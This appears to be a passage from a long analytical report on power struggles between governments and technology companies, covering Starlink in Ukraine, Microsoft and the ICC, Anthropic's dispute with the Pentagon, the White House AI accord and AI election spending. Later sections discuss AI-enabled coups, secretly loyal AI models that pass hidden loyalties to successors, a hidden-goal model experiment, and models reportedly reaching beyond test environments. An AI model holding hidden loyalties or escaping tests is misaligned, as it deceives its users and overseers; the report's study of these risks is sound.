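He may have done that elsewhere. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown in late September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory in the south and east. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that engineers had cut off at least a hundred terminals in areas including part of the Kherson region. A Ukrainian military official said that troops lost contact and failed to surround a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is less certain than the refusal over Crimea, which Musk confirmed.

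When SpaceX refused to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, Ukraine gave way immediately because it could not extend the coverage itself and had almost nothing to withhold from SpaceX. But Ukraine kept attacking the fleet with missiles and other drones, and by October 2023 Russia had moved much of the fleet away from Sevastopol.

Musk himself gave way on money. SpaceX had asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Ukraine's Starlink service, which it estimated at almost $400 million for the following year. CNN published the request in October 2022, and after a public outcry Musk said within days that SpaceX would keep paying. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying the service for Ukraine. SpaceX also began selling Starshield, a separate military version that lets the American government decide how to use it.

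Ukraine still had no good alternative to Starlink. In March 2025, Musk wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, though he added that he never would. Poland, which was paying for many of Ukraine's terminals, said it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. The main European competitor, Eutelsat, had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink.

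SpaceX's control has also helped Ukraine. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals, including on attack drones. In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defense ministry began blocking every terminal in Ukraine that was not on an approved list, which cut off many Russian units. Ukraine could not have done this without SpaceX's cooperation.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

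In February 2025, the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The ICC had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the Trump administration wanted the court to drop the case. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan, and the court's email ran on Microsoft's software.

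The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But Microsoft acknowledged a process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. Its denial contradicts the widely repeated claim that it shut off the whole court, but not the claim that Khan lost his account. It is still unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision.

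The court could only threaten to take its business elsewhere, while the US government could prosecute Microsoft. Microsoft therefore had strong reason to comply, and the company and its government did not fight publicly. This is close to Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect, except that the target was one person at an international court instead of a country. But the pressure did not achieve its main purpose, because the court's judges refused in July 2025 to withdraw the warrant.

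Microsoft had more to lose from worried customers in Europe, where American companies have about 70% of the cloud market. In April it had promised to go to court against any order to suspend its services there. After the United States sanctioned four International Criminal Court judges in June, Microsoft said their email accounts remained active and that it had changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations. But the same month, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's approval.

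European governments mostly responded by trying to depend less on American software. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. That month, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's systems, a project it had begun before Khan lost his account.

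Changing email providers may not be enough to protect staff of the International Criminal Court from American sanctions. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025. He told Le Monde that American companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. He also had trouble with European banks, which often avoid people under American sanctions.

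### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Ukraine and the court could not easily replace their American suppliers. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had far more power over its supplier, Anthropic. Their dispute is the best documented of these clashes because it led to two lawsuits.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. A July 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, required the company to integrate its AI across the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always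 ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

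The Pentagon's supporters saw these limits as a claim to authority over the military. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that a company may decline the government's business but may not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". An account from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, supports this argument. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call them in real time to ask for an exception, which an officer in the middle of an operation could hardly rely on. But the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for years, and Anthropic never stopped it from using Claude in an operation.

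On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

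Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, had up to six months to stop. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The war on Iran began the next day, and the military used Claude in it.

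Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws on March 3. Michael's memo supporting the designation had described the company as hostile, but on the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors and the designation challenged there while she considered the case. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company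 against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might turn Claude off during a military operation, but dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and violated the First Amendment by punishing it for publicly criticizing the administration. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

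On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in this case covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of motive.

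Katsas accepted that the Pentagon might worry about a model that refused to work at a critical moment. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". This could happen with future models, since a new version could refuse tasks that the old one performed, but the evidence that it had already happened was weak. In the one incident Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

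Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had used "manipulate" to mean hostile or deceptive acts, because the word appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Lawyers have noted how broadly the majority's reading could apply. The National Law Review suggests that it could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether it could cover a logistics company that won't send staff to a war zone without protection. No official has tried to apply it in either case, but a power that broad could affect negotiations even if no one uses it.

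Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but Katsas and Lin disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas thought the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it rejected a contract term, whereas Lin thought the Pentagon wanted to make an example of a critic. The timing does not show which judge was right, since Anthropic rejected the term and published its reasons in the same statement. The Pentagon had tolerated Amodei's public advocacy for years, which supports Katsas. But it could have stopped relying on Claude without forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. A likely explanation is that the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic because it refused the term, and also to punish it for refusing publicly.

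RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a closing passage from the D.C. Circuit's decision, in which Katsas called the dangers on both sides "deeply sobering" and held that the president and the secretary must weigh them. The court did not decide whether limits on military AI are wise. On Katsas's view, a company can decline to sell to the military but cannot expect a court to protect its place as a supplier.

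Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, by either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), and the court had not announced a decision by early December.

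Courts rarely grant such requests, but this one has a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, reported on December 2 that the court had declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. That refusal is weak evidence about Anthropic's chances, since four of the judges said new disclosures had made the facts behind the earlier ruling out of date.

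### Who gave way?

Neither side gave way on the contract. Anthropic kept its two limits, the Pentagon kept its policy, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer for Claude.

Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Hegseth had allowed, which ran out at the end of August. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that moving the classified work would take another few weeks. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report based on the BBC's, says that staff were still using Claude in late September to analyze intelligence and support operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, told the BBC that Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was so deeply integrated into the Maven targeting system. In early October, a spokesperson confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's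 products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

The Pentagon therefore needed about seven months to do without one supplier. Anthropic could not exploit this dependence by turning Claude off, because it had no access to the models the Pentagon was running. It could have withheld new models, but it kept working with the government on its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using in the spring.

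The Pentagon's greatest advantage was probably that Anthropic had competitors. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and during the dispute the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept those limits, do without the best AI models, or try to compel a company to supply one. Technology companies have much less power over the government when they compete to supply what it needs.

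The government did not manage to cripple Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the measures took effect. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation cost it billions in lost business. Yet its sales grew rapidly, and its share sale went ahead in the fall. Lin's order in March had blocked the widest measures, including the ban on dealings with military contractors, while Ant had no court that would block the measures against it.

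In June, by contrast, Anthropic immediately obeyed the order restricting Fable and Mythos. Refusing the Pentagon's contract terms meant losing a customer, but defying the June order would have risked prosecution. The company also tried to repair relations with the White House. Amodei met Trump twice in late September and, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono*, signed a Trump-backed agreement on AI development, but Anthropic remained on the blacklist.

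### The four clashes compared

| Clash | What the public side could withhold | What the company could withhold | Who gave way | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group and China | Permission to sell shares and make loans | Payments for about a billion users, though only by ruining itself | Ant | Ten days after Ma's speech for the share sale, more than two years for the rest |
| SpaceX and Ukraine | Almost nothing | Coverage at the front | Ukraine, over Crimea | Immediately |
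| Microsoft, the ICC and the United States | The court could take its business elsewhere, and the United States could prosecute | Email and office software | Microsoft complied with the sanctions, and the prosecutor lost his account | About three months at most |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Contracts and access to military suppliers | New AI models | Neither, on the terms of the contract | The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude |

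Where a company was based mattered more than its size. China and the United States could punish companies on their own territory, whereas Ukraine and the court depended on companies that answered to another government. The American government influenced even the two clashes abroad through its sanctions and its payments for Starlink.

But a foreign government can win if a company wants access to its market. In August 2024, a Brazilian judge blocked Musk's social network X, which had refused to suspend certain users' accounts and had no legal representative in the country. The supreme court also froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts. X then blocked the users' accounts, named a representative and paid about $5 million in fines, and it was back online in less than six weeks. Musk could refuse Ukraine because Ukraine needed Starlink far more than SpaceX needed Ukraine, but X stood to lose millions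 of users in Brazil.

### Why open clashes are a poor sample

A list of open clashes leaves out cases like Libra, where one side gave up before any court case or ban. This can distort the record a great deal. Suppose a government and its technology companies disagree 100 times. In 60 cases, the company expects to lose and quietly complies. In 30, the government expects to lose and drops the matter. Only the other ten become public, and each side wins five of them. The public record suggests that the two sides are equally strong, but the government actually got its way in:

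60 + 5 = 65 cases out of 100

If the first two numbers were reversed, the companies would have won 65, and the public record would look the same. Power exercised without open conflict could therefore matter more than everything in the table.

One clash can also influence later ones. In Anthropic's California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage debate about AI's catastrophic risks. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company might accept "all lawful uses" without argument, and nobody outside the negotiations would know it had wanted different terms. Another might conclude from Anthropic's growing sales that it could afford to refuse.

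These cases also provide little evidence about weak states. China and the United States are the two most powerful countries in the world, and even Ukraine had allies who could pay SpaceX or put pressure on it. A poorer country with a small market may have no such allies, and a company might leave the country rather than obey its laws.

A government's bargaining power also depends on how much it needs the company's service. Nigeria blocked Twitter in June 2021, after the company deleted a post by the president. The government lifted the ban seven months later and said Twitter had agreed to open a local office and pay taxes there. Nigeria had more than 200 million people, which made it worth bargaining with, and its government could do without Twitter. A small country whose hospitals or tax office ran on a foreign company's AI would find it much harder to block that company for so long.

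## Who writes the rules for advanced AI?

Agenda power, or control over what gets decided, leaves few open clashes because companies don't have to defy laws that nobody passed. To study it, one has to look at how people draft, soften and drop proposals. Reporters reconstructed much of this process for an agreement on AI safety that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026.

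### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Infosecurity Magazine lists the four layers of controls and audits that companies with frontier models are supposed to have:

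1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

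Banks organize their risk controls in a similar way, but a government supervisor can also read a bank's reports and punish it. The accord creates no such authority. Stan (2026) points out in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that it has no penalties and no timeline. It also doesn't require a company to show its audits to anyone outside. The board committee is a weak check at Meta too, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace the directors who oversee him.

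Trump called the accord "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line from the accord's text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the pledge. He had discussed AI regulation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. He then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives. Huang gathered support for it. Stan adds that administration officials helped shape the text, and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the signing lunch but did not sign. This is close to the corporation Dahl imagined, in which the president announces policies that the head of sales has suggested.

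### Did the companies keep regulation away?

Several stricter ideas failed or were weakened before the accord. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, describes a pattern in which binding reviews of AI models became voluntary after officials had contact with the industry. An executive order in June let the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agreed.

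In mid-August, officials briefed Trump and leading AI companies on a proposed national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* reports that Zuckerberg told Trump he opposed it. Six weeks later, the companies had an accord that did not include a regulator.

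Constantin notes that the only alternative then under discussion was a voluntary ratings scheme like Hollywood's, so the White House was arguing about how much self-regulation to allow. But the two options are very different, because FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, and a federal agency has to approve its rules. A FINRA for AI would have been much stronger than the accord, even with the companies paying for it.

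The companies also knew more than the public did. In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting new models, which only selected companies would see, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). This makes it hard for anyone else to object to the framework.

### Or did the president choose self-policing?

Trump had opposed new regulation long before Zuckerberg spoke to him in August. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarizes a March plan that ruled out new regulatory bodies and would have overridden state AI laws. In May, Trump put off signing an earlier version of the June order because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). Two weeks before the accord, he called worries about AI the latest hoax, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark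 Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese report. Vice President JD Vance warned that calls for regulation might be a Trojan horse for companies that would benefit from it.

Trump also made the August call himself. One person briefed on it told Politico that Zuckerberg asked him only to appoint people who shared Trump's preference for light rules, not to drop the regulator.

The companies also disagreed among themselves. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea of a FINRA for AI, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. If AI companies as a group controlled the agenda, Hassabis and Amodei would probably have got more of what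 they wanted. Zuckerberg may have succeeded largely because he asked for what the president already preferred.

My reading of this evidence would be too neat if it left Zuckerberg with no influence.

He seems to have had a lot of influence over the text and the timing, but probably less over the decision to do without a regulator.

Self-policing suits officials as well as companies, because without a published standard a company cannot prove that it has complied, and officials can step in when they like. The same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June under export control law.

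### Rules that already bind the companies

The companies face stricter rules in Europe. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by the computing power used in training. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, order a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be roughly:

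0.03 × $200 billion = $6 billion

Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, while Microsoft and Amazon signed it, the reverse of what happened with the accord. Meta is still bound by the law. Companies have had some success in Europe too. In November 2025, after complaints from the industry and the US government, the Commission proposed postponing separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

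California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After companies lobbied against the bill, the governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing it. Counting the RAISE Act as a loss for the industry because it passed would miss this concession.

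Neither state law requires an outside audit, so the accord is stricter in that respect. But a state can sue a company that breaks its law, while nobody can enforce the accord. The industry's allies have tried to get rid of state laws, so far without success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing them.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in what else they would add:

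| Proposal | Main additions |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards in the revised version |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability when models take unintended actions against third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

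None of these proposals had become law by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take another 18 months to take effect. International commitments are weaker still. In the Paris Call, signed on November 9, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

Opponents of a bill have an advantage that has nothing to do with AI. A bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Suppose each of these is an independent coin toss. The chance that the bill passes is:

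0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

A company that wants no law can therefore succeed with much less influence than one that wants a law.

### What the AI industry spent on the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent money on opposing sides of the fight over AI regulation. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for his company. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has ties to Anthropic, spent more than $63 million.

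Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, or 85%, with two still undecided at the time of the report. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17, or 59%. These percentages are a poor measure of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

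Supporting a candidate who is sure to win can still buy access, but the candidate may not agree with the donors on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he ended up favoring state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

Executives and investors spent far more in their own names. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, though he has many interests besides AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of this went to Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. Some of this money passed through Leading the Future, so the totals overlap. A group close to Leading the Future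 also spent $4.8 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, and its candidate lost.

By then the industry had become unpopular. Two-thirds of voters said in exit polls that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. Three days after the election, Rowe (2026) reported in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that the administration had called off an event with two of the accord's main backers. Culpepper and Thelen expected platforms to lose political protection when people started to think as citizens instead of consumers, and something similar may be happening to AI companies.

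### New York's 12th district

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Alex Bores, a state legislator who had been the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Groups that favored AI safety spent more than $19 million to help him, including over $13 million from a group in the Public First network.

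Reported totals for the race differ because they count different groups. The Intercept's figure of $21.3 million covers only the two large networks. Adding $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers and others, gives:

$21.3 million + $3.3 million + $2.5 million = $27.1 million

This matches Transformer's total of over $27 million, while Mukunda's figure is more than $29 million. All of these totals exclude the $10 million or more that former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent on Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher.

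Lasher won by about 39% to 35%, so the side that spent more than twice as much on AI grounds lost. This was hardly a clear victory for the industry, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies involved.

Dahl's formula shows why the effect of the money is hard to measure. Leading the Future's power over the result is the probability that Bores loses if it attacks him, minus the probability that he loses if it doesn't. When it entered the race, the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance of winning, and the day before the vote it gave him 31%. Comparing the two gives:

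0.69 − 0.90 = −0.21

His probability rose after the attack, but the later figure also reflects the rest of the campaign, including the money and press coverage that the attack attracted to his side. Nobody knows what his chances would have been if Leading the Future had not attacked him.

The attack could also have worked by frightening other politicians, as Mukunda argues. Leading the Future seems to have copied Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost, and Congress became much friendlier to crypto. But in 2026 he won a Senate seat by campaigning partly on voters' unease about data centers, and the sponsors of major AI laws in Colorado and California won seats in the House. Leading the Future didn't scare everyone, then, but we can't tell from these results whether any legislators quietly decided against introducing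 a bill.

The fight also cost Leading the Future some support. After OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million.

### Influence or shared aims?

A company has influenced a government only if the government would otherwise have acted differently. In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that large technology companies and populist leaders have different reasons for disliking regulators and courts that slow them down. They could therefore support the same weak rules without either persuading the other.

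Drafts of the accord would help distinguish influence from a shared aim. If officials had put in a penalty or a regulator and Zuckerberg's side had taken it out, that would be good evidence of influence. If his first draft was already as strict as anything officials wanted, a shared aim would seem more likely. The timing is mixed evidence, because Trump opposed new regulators before the August call, but the proposal for a FINRA-style body lost ground after it.

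Even if officials sincerely share the companies' aim, the companies may have led them to adopt it. Zuckerberg wrote in August that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. An official who has heard this argument from executives for years may come to believe it without any pressure, which is the kind of power that Lukes thought hardest to detect. But officials also have their own reasons to worry about China, and executives who wanted more regulation had access to the same officials.

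The new Congress may provide a better test by separating what the companies want from what the president wants. If most of the accord's signers endorsed one of the bills and Trump vetoed it anyway, the preference for self-policing would look like his own. If he dropped his objections soon after Zuckerberg did, with no change in public opinion, that preference would look much more like Zuckerberg's.

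## Could a lead in AI put one company beyond the reach of governments?

Any law on AI depends on the government's ability to make companies obey it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that governments could lose this ability over the company with the most capable AI. Her worry applies even if AI systems never try to seize power for themselves.

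Cotra begins by arguing that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This has already started in software, where AI finds flaws so quickly that developers need AI to repair them in time. She thinks auditors may come to need it to catch faster and subtler fraud, and police to stop drones that can hunt down anyone. Eventually, every country's armed forces would depend entirely on AI to defend them against everyone else's.

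AI would give no single company much power if several companies sold equally good AI. At present several do, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in capability. Cotra sees a good chance that the leader would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Other companies' AI might then be too weak to defend against it. If Anthropic were the leader, people might have to rely on Claude for protection against Claude.

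The government would then depend on one supplier. Cotra writes that if that supplier had trained its AI to obey the company's chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

Defenders don't always need AI as good as the attacker's. A bank can require a phone call to a known number before sending a large payment, however clever the fraudster's AI is. But defenses like this take time, which an army at war may not have.

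### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a few people might use advanced AI to take over a country. They considered company executives as well as heads of state and military officers.

Coup leaders, like dictators, have always needed help from people who could refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI systems that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle. Exclusive access to the best models could also give a small group an advantage, since those models might plan, hack and design weapons better than anything its opponents had.

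The third danger is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users but serves a few people instead. If such systems helped train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Anthropic showed in court that it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, but a loyalty trained into the model beforehand would work without the company having any further access.

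A customer probably could not detect a secret loyalty in a model. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A government that only buys AI has access closer to the fourth team's. But training a secret loyalty into a model today would probably require several engineers to cooperate or fail to notice, and any of them could expose it. This protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the research.

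### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its closest rival when its AI becomes good enough to speed up its own development. The rival reaches the same point three months later. If AI makes progress ten times as fast, the leader has by then gained:

3 months × 10 = 30 months of progress at the old pace

If progress only doubles, because researchers have to wait for computers to test their ideas, the lead is much smaller:

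3 months × 2 = 6 months of progress at the old pace

The gap stops growing once the rival speeds up too, unless AI progress keeps getting faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, illustrates such gaps with Claude's progress. In late 2023, Claude could not process photos. Two years later, according to Anthropic, it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app. A 30-month lead would be a bigger gap than that.

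Making researchers ten times as fast does not make progress ten times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to improve twice as fast overall. Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. AI assistance mostly speeds up the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put the growth in training compute at about 4.5-fold a year, and its two estimates for better methods, threefold each, multiply to ninefold. Together, these make:

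4.5 × 9 ≈ 40-fold a year

Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which is a gain of 40 × 40, or 1,600-fold. If compute still grows only 4.5-fold, better methods have to supply the rest:

1,600 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 360-fold a year

That equals about 2.7 ninefold improvements in a year instead of one, so methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and compute matter equally, so that with compute fixed, progress on methods rises only with the square root of labor. To find methods 2.7 times as fast, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast:

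2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 7

She then raises her estimate to roughly ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She calls this very uncertain. But if her model is about right, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the speed of progress, and a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the original pace instead of 30.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Cotra was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that found the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Her colleagues wrote it, but she did not work on it or see the unredacted version. According to the main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

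The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. These figures make a large difference to the value of a lead:

| Progress compared with the old pace | Value of a three-month lead, at the old pace |
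|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest estimate) | 3.3 months |
| 1.4 times (including other companies' models) | 4.2 months |
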